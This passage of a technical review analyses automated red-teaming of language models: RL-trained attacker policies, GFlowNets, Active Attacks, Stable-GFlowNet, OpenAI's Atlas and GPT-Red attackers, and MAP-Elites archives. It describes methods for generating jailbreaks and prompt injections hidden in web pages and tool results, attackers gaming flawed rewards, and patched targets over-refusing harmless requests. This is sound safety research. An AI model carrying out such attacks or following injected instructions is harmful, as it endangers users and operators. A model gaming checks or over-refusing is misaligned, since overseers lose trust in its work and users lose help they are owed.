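Both tasks targeted GPT-4 Turbo, using policies that were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training. For prompt injection, the policies trained on instructions hidden in web pages. The test used 1,102 new goals, with the instructions hidden in the results of function calls. The goals were mostly harmless in themselves, such as making the model include a link or repeat a phrase. For unsafe content, the test used 654 new goals, and a moderation classifier determined which attacks had succeeded.

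Each policy made ten attempts per goal. Beutel and colleagues appear to compute variety among the prompts for all goals at each attempt, then average over the ten attempts. The table gives the mean of three runs for each trained method.

| Method | Injection: success | Injection: variety (overall / style) | Unsafe content: success | Unsafe content: variety (overall / style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
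| Untrained generator | 2% | 0.23 / 0.78 | 1% | 0.24 / 0.67 |
| Moderation score as the only success reward | – | – | 96% | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | – | – | 69% | 0.08 / 0.21 |
| Goal rules and example similarity | 32% | 0.21 / 0.56 | 89% | 0.11 / 0.31 |
| Same, penalised for repeating earlier attempts | 42% | 0.20 / 0.50 | 86% | 0.15 / 0.38 |
| Same, with the penalty on style only | 35% | 0.20 / 0.62 | 79% | 0.14 / 0.48 |

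On prompt injection, the trained policies' prompts are nearly as varied overall as the untrained generator's. Most of that variety must come from the goals and their examples, because the policy with no penalty for repetition produces prompts as varied as those of the other two. The style penalty may have added some variety, but the gain in style variety, from 0.56 to 0.62, is smaller than the differences between runs, which reached 0.15. The printed prompts are stronger evidence that the penalty had an effect. Without it, the policy mostly repeated itself from one attempt to the next, while with it the policy changed the text.

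The style penalty had a clearer effect on unsafe content. Style variety rose from 0.31 to 0.48, with a spread of only 0.04 in each case. Success fell from 89% to 79%, but this drop is within the spread between runs.

But on this task the policies largely ignored their goals. When Beutel and colleagues checked responses against each goal's criterion, the policy trained on single attempts met it 15% of the time, and the two trained on sequences of attempts met it 3% of the time. A policy told to elicit one kind of dangerous advice usually elicited something else that the moderation classifier flagged. The goals therefore produced much less variety in failures than their number suggests.

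This probably happened because the reward averaged the score from the goal's rule with the moderation score. A policy that found an approach that always scores 0.95 on moderation but never meets the goal would receive 0.475 every time. If a success scores 1 on the rule and 0.9 on moderation, and a failure scores 0 on both, the policy would have to meet its goals half the time to receive as much. Multiplying the two scores would have reduced the reward for the off-goal approach to zero. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an alternative but don't report a test of it. The problem didn't arise on prompt injection, where attacks were scored only by the goal's rule.

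A further experiment, with one run per configuration, also suggests that rewarding each prompt for resembling a different example attack increased variety more than checking for a different result. On unsafe content, the goal rules alone left the policy about as repetitive as plain reinforcement learning, while rewarding similarity to the example attacks raised variety considerably.

The curiosity baseline's success rate was erratic, with a spread of 42 points. Beutel and colleagues also found its prompts "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their diversity score. Their version of the baseline compared prompts with only the last ten batches, whereas Hong and colleagues compared them with everything the policy had generated.

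The untrained generator is a fair check that the goals don't work as attacks by themselves, but it could have been stronger. Every method ran at temperature 0, so it always chose the most probable next token. Drawing many random samples for each goal would have given the untrained model more chances to find an attack and made it closer to a random search.

### Goals the policy did not train on

A list of goals is more useful if the policy can also pursue goals added later. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes an attempt by NVIDIA researchers to train such a policy. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. They trained on 15 goals, most of them involving insults, slurs, threats and sexual content. They held back six that involve code or control characters, such as generating malware or importing software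 packages that don't exist.

For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples of the behaviour and ways to disguise the request. The researchers combined these into 36,220 training instructions for the policy, a version of Qwen3-8B. Each instruction specifies both what to ask for and how to disguise it, whereas Beutel and colleagues supplied the topics and left the policy to vary its tactics.

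The large model also wrote five yes-or-no questions for each goal, which a judge used to score the target's responses. The reward has three levels, which don't reflect severity: −0.2 for output from which no attack can be extracted, 0 for a well-formed attack that fails, and 1 for one that succeeds.

On new instructions for the training goals, the best policy succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.9% for Qwen3-8B before training. On the held-out goals, it succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% before training, and another policy trained against a different target reached 37.8%. The held-out results are better evidence that the policy learned something general, because garak's detectors, which played no part in the training, scored them. The held-out gains were also much smaller, at 8.5 and 16.9 percentage points compared with 51.1. Each result comes from a single run.

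Detailed instructions got the untrained model to 33.9% without any reinforcement learning. The untrained generator in the OpenAI experiments succeeded only 1% or 2% of the time, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the targets and judges were different.

The detectors are also flawed. The malware detector checks only whether the response contains code in a form it recognises, so it accepts harmless scripts and misses some malicious ones. When the NVIDIA researchers used this detector as the reward in an earlier experiment, the policy learned to make vague requests for a script. They saw little of this in the policy trained with written questions. For some held-out goals, success was zero both before and after training, because the generated instructions had drifted from what the detector checks for.

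Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied, on average, than those from the best trained policies. Among the trained policies, however, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks, the reverse of the usual trade-off between success and variety. The variety probably comes from the instructions, so a policy that succeeds on more of them succeeds with more of the prescribed examples and disguises.

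The researchers then added a reward for variety, with the same weight as the reward for success. The variety reward compares each new attack with a fixed set of attacks that the untrained model wrote for the training instructions, and rises as the average similarity falls. It doesn't penalise redundancy, because the policy's own attacks never enter the set. A policy could repeat one unusual attack and receive the same bonus each time. The reward also does the opposite of Beutel and colleagues' example similarity, which rewards a prompt for staying close to an untrained model's attack on the same goal. Rewarding distance from typical attacks on the training goals may partly reward attacks that stray from those goals.

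The term nevertheless helped in one of the two configurations, with Qwen3-8B as both target and judge and one epoch of training (one pass over the data). Success on the training goals fell slightly, but success on the held-out goals rose, and the successful attacks became more varied than even the untrained model's. The other configuration used Gemma-3-12B as both target and judge and three epochs of training. It had produced the best policy without the term, but training collapsed when the term was added. The paper shows the size of these changes only in plots, and describes the success rates after the collapse as "extremely low".

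The two configurations differ in target, judge and length of training, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the collapse. The scale of the rewards may also matter. The reward for a success is 1.0 in the main text but 0.2 in the appendix on diversity. This difference is minor when success is the only reward, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but it matters a great deal once there is a second term. If the reward for a success is 0.2 and the variety term is the negative of the average similarity, lowering that similarity by 0.2 would add as much reward as a successful attack.

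### Rewarding new topics

A reward for varied topics could in principle replace the list. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that measures based on wording or general embeddings miss repeated topics. In their tests against GPT-4o, a policy trained with a novelty bonus for unusual tokens wrote mostly about assassins, and one trained on success alone wrote mostly about hackers.

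Ding and colleagues measure topic with the internal representations of Llama Guard, a safety classifier trained to distinguish categories of harm, which takes the prompt and response together as input. The topic score is one minus the average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbours. They checked the measure on existing collections of jailbreak prompts. Prompts that shared a template but covered many topics scored 0.11 to 0.15, while prompts with many templates and one topic scored 0.03 to 0.05. With an ordinary sentence embedding, the single-topic prompts scored as high as the many-topic prompts or higher. The method is meant to discard style and keep topic, roughly the opposite of the style penalty.

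Ding and colleagues combine toxicity $a$ and topic variety $b$ with a harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, which depends mostly on the smaller of the two. If toxicity is 0.5 and topic variety is 0.1, the reward is 0.17. Raising toxicity to 0.9 increases the reward by only 8%, to 0.18, while raising topic variety to 0.2 increases it by 71%, to 0.29. With a product, the gains would be 80% and 100%. Topic variety rarely exceeds 0.15 in these experiments, so the harmonic mean gives the policy much less incentive to make successful attacks more toxic.

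The policy also receives an ordinary snippet of Reddit text with each request and has to work a harmful intent into that setting. The snippets give it varied starting points, but it has no list of harmful goals. A consistency reward is higher when the target's response resembles the snippet. The full reward is the harmonic mean of this reward and the first result, reduced if the prompts are too repetitive in wording or sentence meaning.

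Ding and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4o help separate the two sources of variety. The last column is the success rate, in percent, times the average topic variety of the successful prompts.

| Method | Success | Topic variety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.136 | 3.2 |
| RedTopic without the consistency reward | 61.8% | 0.028 | 1.7 |
| RedTopic with names of harm categories instead of snippets | 6.7% | 0.283 | 1.9 |
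| DiveR-CT | 79.9% | 0.017 | 1.4 |
| DiveR-CT with the topic reward added | 48.1% | 0.048 | 2.3 |
| CALM | 82.7% | 0.011 | 0.9 |
| CALM with the topic reward added | 51.8% | 0.036 | 1.9 |

Adding the topic reward to the two older methods roughly tripled their topic variety but lowered their success rate by about 30 points. So a policy can learn to vary its topics, but only a little. Removing the consistency reward from RedTopic cut its topic variety by four-fifths, even with the topic reward still in place. Most of RedTopic's variety therefore seems to depend on tying each test to a different snippet. Naming the harm categories directly gave twice as much variety, but few of those prompts worked.

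The product adds up distances between embeddings, so it isn't a count, though Ding and colleagues describe it as the number of distinct topic-level weaknesses that a method finds in 100 tests. By this measure, they report that RedTopic finds 50% more on average. They also sorted successful prompts into 12 harm categories, which is easier to interpret. Among the methods without preset topics, RedTopic's successful prompts were the most evenly spread across these categories, with 21% higher entropy. Its lead in topic variety depends on the target. Against a 14-billion-parameter open model, CALM's successful prompts were more varied (0.080 against RedTopic's 0.066), though RedTopic succeeded twice as often.

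### Trained attackers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning to attack Atlas, the company's browser, in which an AI agent can read pages and take actions for the user. Before settling on an attack, the model tries versions of it on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because harms such as an unauthorised email or bank transaction may take the agent many steps, so the success or failure of an attack is clear only at the end.

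OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies not seen in its human red-teaming or in outside reports, and that the company used them to train a more resistant version of the agent. The post describes no reward for diversity. It also gives no success rate or comparison with an untrained attacker, so readers cannot tell how much the training contributed to these discoveries.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later attacker in more detail. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a collection of defender models on a wide range of scenarios, each specifying what the attacker could control and what counted as success. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Here too, OpenAI mentions no separate reward for diversity. It says GPT-Red was "forced to discover stronger and more diverse attacks" as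 the defenders became more resistant.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. In Tava's experiments, a policy that trained alongside its target narrowed later than one facing a frozen target, but ended up just as narrow. OpenAI used many defenders and scenarios, while Tava used one small target, and this could make a large difference. But the scenarios also supply varied goals, much like the lists in the earlier work, and OpenAI doesn't report how varied the attacks would be within a single scenario.

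GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios that it hadn't trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The post doesn't report how many attempts each side made. In ten other scenarios, GPT-Red stole data from a coding agent more often than GPT-5.5 did with instructions alone, and used fewer tokens. This comparison is more relevant for judging the training, because the baseline is a capable model without it. These published results measure the strength of the attacks but not their variety, since one attack that worked in 84% of the scenarios would score the same as a different attack for each.

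## Sampling in proportion to reward and patching the target

Besides giving the policy a list of goals, researchers have tried to make its prompts more varied by changing how it trains. One approach trains the policy to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so that it still writes good prompts when a better one exists. Another fine-tunes the target to refuse the attacks that the policy has found, so that repeating them no longer earns reward.

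### Sampling instead of maximising

Suppose one prompt scores 0.90 with the judge and an unrelated one scores 0.89. A policy that maximises its average score should write only the first. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to keep writing both. It uses generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which are methods for drawing samples in proportion to a reward. Other researchers had applied them to problems such as designing biological sequences.

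Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, a follow-up to this work, give the distribution that the policy should reach as

$$p(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big).$$

Here $r(x)$ is the judge's average score for the target's responses to prompt $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under a reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy prefers high scores.

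If the reference model is equally likely to write two kinds of prompt, one scoring 0.9 and the other 0.6, then with $\beta=0.1$ the policy should write the first kind $e^{0.3/0.1}=e^3\approx 20$ times as often as the second. With $\beta=0.3$, the ratio is only $e\approx 2.7$, and the lower-scoring kind's share rises from about 5% to 27%. Lee and colleagues use the average logarithm of the judge's score instead of the score itself, which strengthens the preference for higher-scoring prompts. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, and if every response to a given prompt received the same score, the ratio would be $(0.9/0.6)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1.

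This example assumes that the reference model is equally likely to write both kinds. If both score 0.9 but the reference model writes the first 99 times as often, a perfectly trained policy will too. Proportional sampling still produces rare failures, but only at their natural rate, which may be tiny.

Yun and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has the same ideal solution. The policies that Perez and colleagues trained with such a penalty still came to produce much less varied outputs, either because a low weight makes the ideal distribution narrow or because training did not reach that distribution. The main argument for GFlowNets is therefore how they are trained.

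### The loss, the buffer and the second stage

Write $R(x)$ for the right-hand side of the formula above. A policy $p_\theta$ that matches the distribution gives each prompt the probability $R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $R$ over all possible prompts. Nobody can compute that sum, so training learns an estimate of $Z$ along with the policy, using the trajectory-balance loss

$$\mathcal L(x)=\big(\log Z+\log p_\theta(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2.$$

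The loss is the squared difference between the log of the probability that the policy assigns to a prompt and the log of the probability that the prompt would have if prompts were sampled in proportion to their reward.

Suppose a prompt has a log-probability of −29 under the reference model and scores 0.9, with $\beta=0.1$. Then $\log R=-29+9=-20$. If $\log Z$ is 5, the policy should give the prompt a log-probability of −25, which makes it about 55 times as likely as under the reference model. If the policy gives it −28, the loss is 9 and training makes the prompt more likely. If the policy writes it far too often, with a log-probability of −10, the loss is 225 and training makes it less likely even though it works, which would never happen with a reward for success alone.

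The loss also applies to any prompt, whichever policy wrote it, so Lee and colleagues keep a replay buffer of earlier prompts and their scores. Each training prompt is equally likely to come from the buffer or from the current policy, which is sometimes sampled with more or less randomness than usual. The policy can keep learning from a rare successful prompt after it has stopped generating that prompt. PPO learns from the policy's own recent prompts, so it can't easily reuse old ones.

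Even so, the judge's score and the reference probability are hard to balance. Lee and colleagues list three prompts that all score above 0.9 but have reference log-probabilities of −83, −88 and −26. With their settings, the policy should write the third more than $10^{24}$ times as often as either of the others, mainly because it is much shorter. Giving the judge more weight would reduce the influence of the reference probability but would also push the policy towards odd text that the judge misclassifies.

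Their solution is to add a second training stage. They collect every prompt the first stage found that scored above 0.7 and was at least minimally fluent, then go back to the starting model and train it to imitate them all. A prompt that scored 0.71 counts as much as one that scored 0.99, so the finished policy doesn't sample in proportion to reward.

### How well the two stages worked

Lee and colleagues used each method to train a small GPT-2 policy to attack Gemma-2b-it, a safety-tuned Google model, and then tested the prompts on models the policy had not attacked during training. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a harmful response, averaged over five runs.

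| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator shown example attacks | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% |

Plain reinforcement learning produced almost identical prompts, which worked on Gemma-2b-it and on only one of the ten other models. The two-stage method succeeded less often on those two models, but it succeeded 23% to 77% of the time on the other nine, where plain reinforcement learning never did. On every model but one, the first stage alone did worse than an untrained generator that had seen five example attacks, so without the second stage the method would mostly have lost to something close to random sampling.

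The novelty baseline, which scored zero, also found no prompt good enough to enter the second-stage collection in a separate run against Llama-2-7b-chat, while the GFlowNet found 9,021. Hong and colleagues had reported 196 successes for their version on the same model, but they used a different judge. The choice of judge can affect the results. When Lee and colleagues trained a GFlowNet with a hate-speech classifier in place of Llama Guard, the policy learned prompts that the target refused. The classifier gave one of those refusals a toxicity score of 0.90, while Llama Guard gave it 0.01.

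Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) applied the two stages to newer small models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. Supervised fine-tuning on existing attacks gave a success rate of 8%, and adding both stages raised it to 79%. The average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so training here increased both success and variety. They still list high similarity as a weakness of the method, and their results changed with the choice of judge. They did not compare the method with another form of reinforcement learning.

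### Active Attacks: removing the reward for known failures

Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet policies still converge on the prompts that are easiest to find. Against one target, all six GFlowNet prompts they print ask how to find out where someone lives. The wording varies enough to give a reasonable embedding distance, but Llama Guard puts them all in its privacy category.

The Active Attacks method interrupts training every 1,000 steps to patch the target. It takes the successful prompts found so far, has the target write a refusal to each, and fine-tunes the target on those refusals. It then empties the replay buffer, whose scores are now out of date, and replaces the policy with a fresh copy of the starting model. Over 5,000 steps, five policies attack the target in turn, the last after four patches. A final policy learns to imitate the successful prompts from all five.

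The patch penalizes redundancy by changing $r(x)$, without any need to compare embeddings or count shared words. In the earlier example, the kind of prompt scoring 0.9 was 20 times as likely as the kind scoring 0.6. If the patch lowers the first kind's score to 0.05 and leaves the second's unchanged, the new policy should generate the second kind $e^{5.5}\approx 245$ times as often as the first.

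Patching the target still relies on a measure of similarity, which is now how the target itself generalises. If training the target to refuse one request for a home address makes it refuse all of them, every rewording becomes redundant, even those an embedding would place far apart. If the target learns to refuse only one phrasing, the next policy can earn the same reward with another. If it learns to refuse anything that mentions an address, the patch hides distinct failures. This seems a better measure than embedding distance for a developer who wants to know what one fix would cover, though it is harder to inspect.

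The penalty also takes effect only when the target is patched, so between patches a policy can repeat one failure thousands of times with no penalty except from the GFlowNet loss.

Restarting the policy may matter as much as patching the target. In Tava's experiments, updating the target without restarting the policy did not prevent narrowing. Yun and colleagues don't compare Active Attacks with a policy that restarts against an unpatched target. That comparison would show how much of the variety comes from five fresh attempts alone.

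### Defence rates and the two cross-attack figures

To compare methods, Yun and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each trained policy, fine-tuned a copy of the original target to refuse them, and attacked that copy with prompts from every method. The defence rate is the share of attacks that fail. The first column is an average over six attack methods, and every figure is an average over four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with three seeds each.

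| Source of the prompts used for tuning | All attacks | GFlowNet's attacks | Active Attacks' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 39.59% | 3.45% | 11.25% |
| Untrained generator shown examples | 52.32% | 18.99% | 17.26% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 82.86% | 60.83% | 51.47% |
| GFlowNet | 91.00% | 97.89% | 71.86% |
| Active Attacks | 99.71% | 99.76% | 99.56% |

The overall averages overstate how well every method works, because two of the six attack methods fail about 98% of the time even against an untuned target. The averages also include each method's own attacks. The ranking stays the same without those attacks, with averages of 79.4%, 89.6% and 99.7% for the last three rows. The methods differ more clearly in the last column. A target tuned on GFlowNet prompts is still vulnerable to more than a quarter of Active Attacks' prompts, which is good evidence that Active Attacks found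 failures that the GFlowNet had missed.

The abstract instead describes an improvement in cross-attack success "from 0.07% to 31.28%", a gain of more than 400 times. The two figures measure different attacks on different targets, although the wording suggests a before-and-after result. Active Attacks' prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target tuned on GFlowNet prompts, and GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target tuned on Active Attacks' prompts. Both figures are for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The averages over all four models are 28.14% for Active Attacks and 0.24% for GFlowNet.

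The ratio of the two rates depends almost entirely on the tiny denominator, 0.07%. Its standard deviation is 0.09 percentage points, so another set of seeds could easily halve the ratio. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the GFlowNet prompts never succeeded, which would make the gain infinite. The asymmetry is real and large, but "28% against almost nothing" describes it better than a multiple.

Yun and colleagues also report that Active Attacks found failures in 6 of Llama Guard's 11 hazard categories, while each of the other trained methods converged on one. They support this with six printed prompts per method, too few to show that a policy never produces prompts outside one category. They also plot categorical distance, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall in different categories. This is easier to interpret than embedding distance, but it counts prompts that the classifier labels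 harmless as a twelfth category, so a policy that writes half hateful prompts and half harmless ones would score 0.5 for variety.

On the smallest target, patching added 78 minutes, or about 6%, to the 22 hours and 34 minutes of GFlowNet training. All the reinforcement learning methods had the same number of queries to the judge. Yun and colleagues say that the method works with a different judge, but the success rate they give, 87.35% ± 0.15, is identical to one for the original judge, so one of the two may be a copying error.

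### Stable-GFlowNet: noisy rewards and an unstable estimate

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, try to fix the GFlowNet's training and leave the target alone. They blame part of the narrowing on the estimate of $Z$. If the estimate of $\log Z$ is too high by 3, the loss treats every prompt as $e^3$ times too likely and pushes down good and bad prompts alike until the estimate recovers. Their loss compares two prompts instead:

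$$\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2.$$

$Z$ would divide both probabilities, so it cancels in their ratio. If one prompt's reward is three times the other's, the policy should generate it three times as often, whatever the value of $Z$.

Each comparison between a pair of prompts contains the noise of two scores. The target samples its responses at random, so the same prompt may score 0.9 once and 0.6 the next. Kwon and colleagues discard any pair whose rewards differ by less than a set amount on a log scale. At their setting of 0.5, they would discard a pair scoring 0.9 and 0.6, where the difference is 0.41, and keep one scoring 0.9 and 0.5, where it is 0.59. In theory, this doesn't change the ideal policy as long as enough other pairs link the two prompts, for instance if training compares each of them with a prompt that scores 0.1.

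They also drop $p_{\text{ref}}$ from the reward, because it confines the policy to prompts that are already likely under the reference model. Removing it without a replacement made the search collapse into gibberish, which the judge scores 0.2 or 0.3 more or less at random. A filter therefore cuts the reward of any prompt whose seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. Considering only these tokens avoids penalising prompts for being long.

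Kwon and colleagues grouped the successful prompts among 1,024 from each method into clusters of similar meaning and called each cluster a unique attack.

| Method | Success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator shown example attacks | 2.5% | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The new loss accounts for less of this gain than the paper's title suggests. In the ablations, replacing the reference probability with the fluency filter raised the original GFlowNet from 14 unique attacks to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raised that to 108, and ignoring noisy pairs raised it to 121. Two simpler losses, which replace $\log Z$ with the mean or median over the batch, reached 106 and 110. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the pairwise loss by itself is no better than these two,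 and that it is useful because it allows noisy pairs to be filtered out.

A cluster also isn't the same as a weakness. The 134 clusters fall into seven of the judge's harm categories, with violent crime the largest, while the GFlowNet's prompts fall into four. Stable-GFlowNet also leads under two other clustering methods, by factors of 4.5 and 6. The buffer follows a rule from Lee and colleagues that admits only prompts with a cosine similarity below 0.4, presumably to those already in it, so these methods still compare prompts explicitly.

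The untrained generator's result deserves more attention than Kwon and colleagues give it. It found slightly more unique attacks than the trained GFlowNet and several times as many as PPO, from only about 26 successes. The comparison also leaves out the tests used in training. If a run lasts the 400 steps in their cost table, the policy generates roughly 25,000 fresh prompts before evaluation. With that many prompts, the untrained generator would get about 650 successes at its usual rate. How many would be distinct is unknown, but it could well be more than 134. Stable-GFlowNet clearly beats the other trained methods, and its finished policy can keep producing attacks at a high rate, but the experiment doesn't show that training is the most efficient way to find many different failures once each.

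Active Attacks is not among the baselines, so it is unclear whether stabilising training makes patching unnecessary. The two could also be combined, since patching changes only the rewards.

### What patching costs

Patching changes the target, so later policies no longer attack the system that the test was meant to measure. A prompt that works in the fourth round exposes a failure in a target that has been patched three times. The original may share that failure, or the fine-tuning may have introduced it. Success rates from different rounds also aren't comparable, because a drop could mean that the policy got worse or that the target became harder to attack.

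The remedy is to keep an untouched copy of the target and rerun every test on it. Yun and colleagues did this for the final policy by testing it on untuned targets. Its prompts succeeded 88.75% of the time, compared with 96.55% for the GFlowNet's, so most of what Active Attacks learned applies to the original models. But the final policy imitates prompts from all five rounds, and the average doesn't show how many of the prompts found in later rounds also work on the original models. Those later prompts matter most because the first round is an ordinary GFlowNet.

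Patches can also make the target refuse harmless requests, which would hide failures from the search and inflate the defence rate. *CoDeL* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, describes such refusals as a common effect of plain adversarial training and scores the user's task separately from safety to prevent them. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) describes a similar loop that mixes harmless examples into each round of tuning.

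Yun and colleagues used six general benchmarks to test whether patching damaged the target, and found almost no change. Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU, for example, went from 43.2% to 43.6%. But those benchmarks don't measure refusals of innocent questions, and some of the "attacks" printed in the paper are innocent. One is a request for the standard treatment for tetanus, which the judge classifies as specialised advice. A target that learns to refuse this request becomes less useful, but the method counts the refusal as an improvement in safety.

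Patching requires fine-tuning, so the method also needs the target's weights. A tester who can only send prompts to a commercial model would have to patch a substitute. That might work, since models of up to 70 billion parameters reached defence rates of at least 97% after fine-tuning on prompts found on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. However, the attacks in that test came from searches on the small model, so the test would not show failures that only the larger models have.

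How serious these drawbacks are depends on the purpose of the search. *AgenticRed* (2026), which evolves whole red-teaming systems, points out that safety teams keep patching deployed models anyway. If a team will ship the patched model, the later rounds test something close to the product. Patching does make it harder to compare search methods, since each method ends up facing a different series of targets. *ACEA* (2026) proposes a common arena in which any attacker can be run against any defender, which would at least let researchers test the finished policies on the same systems.

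## Archives: one best test for each kind of failure

Patching stops a known failure from earning reward, but it changes the target. A search can also discourage repetition by keeping an archive of one test for each kind of failure. A new test enters the archive only if it exposes a new kind of failure or a worse failure than the stored test of the same kind. The idea comes from evolutionary search, and researchers have since combined it with reinforcement learning.

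### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced an algorithm called MAP-Elites for problems such as robot design. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of cells, which the algorithm fills as follows:

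1. Generate some random designs and put each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its design.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the design there, which it then replaces.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The result is the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight. In red-teaming, tests replace robots, severity replaces speed, and features of the failure replace height and weight.

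This rule accounts for severity, novelty and redundancy together. If the best test in a cell has severity $e$ (0 for an empty cell), a new test of severity $s$ raises the archive's total by

$$\max(0,\ s-e).$$

Suppose an archive receives the four invented tests used earlier to compare reward rules. Severe test A (0.9) adds 0 because its cell already holds a near-copy at 0.9. Moderate test B (0.6) and harmless test C (0.1) fall in empty cells, so they add 0.6 and 0.1. Severe test D (0.8) adds 0.1 because the best test in its cell scores 0.7. The severe repeat adds nothing and the harmless novelty adds little, without any weight or threshold to tune. But A would also add nothing if it were a completely different failure that fell in the same cell.

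Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with random sampling on a small neural-network problem, with 20 runs and the same number of evaluations for each method. They kept the best random design for each cell, so random sampling had an archive too. MAP-Elites did better on all four measures, including coverage. Random sampling came second on coverage, ahead of an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance and another that also rewarded novelty. Mouret and Clune call the data preliminary, but the result suggests that a search focused on performance can cover less than a random one.

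### Coverage and the QD-score

Such methods are called quality-diversity (QD) algorithms. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a test, and the QD-score is the sum of the stored tests' severities. The table shows three invented archives on a grid of 20 cells.

| Archive | Coverage | QD-score | Cells at severity 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cells at 0.9 | 25% | 4.5 | 5 |
| 12 cells at 0.6 | 60% | 7.2 | 0 |
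| 20 cells at 0.25 | 100% | 5.0 | 0 |

The second archive has a QD-score 60% higher than the first but contains no severe failures. The third also scores higher than the first on both measures, although all its failures are mild. A developer preparing a broad safety review might reasonably prefer the second archive, while one deciding whether to delay a release would probably want the first. An archive profile, which reports the share of cells above each of several severity levels, lets a reader distinguish the three archives.

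An empty cell may mean that the search missed a failure or that the target has no failure of that kind. The grid also grows quickly as features are added. With ten values per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) fixes the number of regions in advance, so adding features doesn't increase it.

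### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to prompts without training a policy. Its grid has 10 risk categories and 10 attack styles. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit a different cell, and the target answers the new prompt. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the cell keeps whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer.

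Asking which of two answers is worse comes closer to measuring severity than a classifier's confidence does. It works even when both answers would get the top score on a fixed scale.

The search chooses the cell before the model writes the prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore do not need a classifier to assign prompts to cells, and they note that such a classifier could be inaccurate. However, each prompt then counts towards the cell the model was told to write for, even if the model did not follow that instruction. One of the two classifiers that measured success checked for the intended risk category, but neither checked the attack style.

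After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive for Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded. The search used a filter that rejected rewritten prompts if their wording was too close to the original's. Without the filter, success rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are to each other, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts in many cells. A full grid can therefore still contain many near-copies of the same test.

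Rainbow Teaming also outperformed a baseline that wrote each prompt without building on stored ones, which is close to combining categories and styles at random. On a separate task, finding trivia questions that the target answers wrongly, Rainbow Teaming covered 97% of the grid with an average quality of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 for the baseline. Most of the coverage on this task came from having a list of cells to write for.

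Samvelyan and colleagues then fine-tuned the target on refusals to the prompts from 12 archives. The success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search on the same grid still reached a 39% success rate. Fine-tuning may have introduced some of these failures, but more likely each cell contains many more failures than a few archives can hold. *RainbowPlus* (2025) addresses this by keeping every prompt that passes a quality threshold in each cell.

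### Training policies to fill the grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use a grid to train policies. Their method, QDRT, combines 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, giving 154 cells. The policy's instructions name a cell, and its reward for writing prompt $x$ is

$$r(c,a,x)=\mathbb E_y\big[p(c\mid x,y)\;p(a\mid x)\;u(x,y)\big].$$

Here $u$ is Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that the response $y$ is unsafe. The other two factors are the probabilities that the response belongs to the requested category $c$ and that the prompt uses the requested style $a$.

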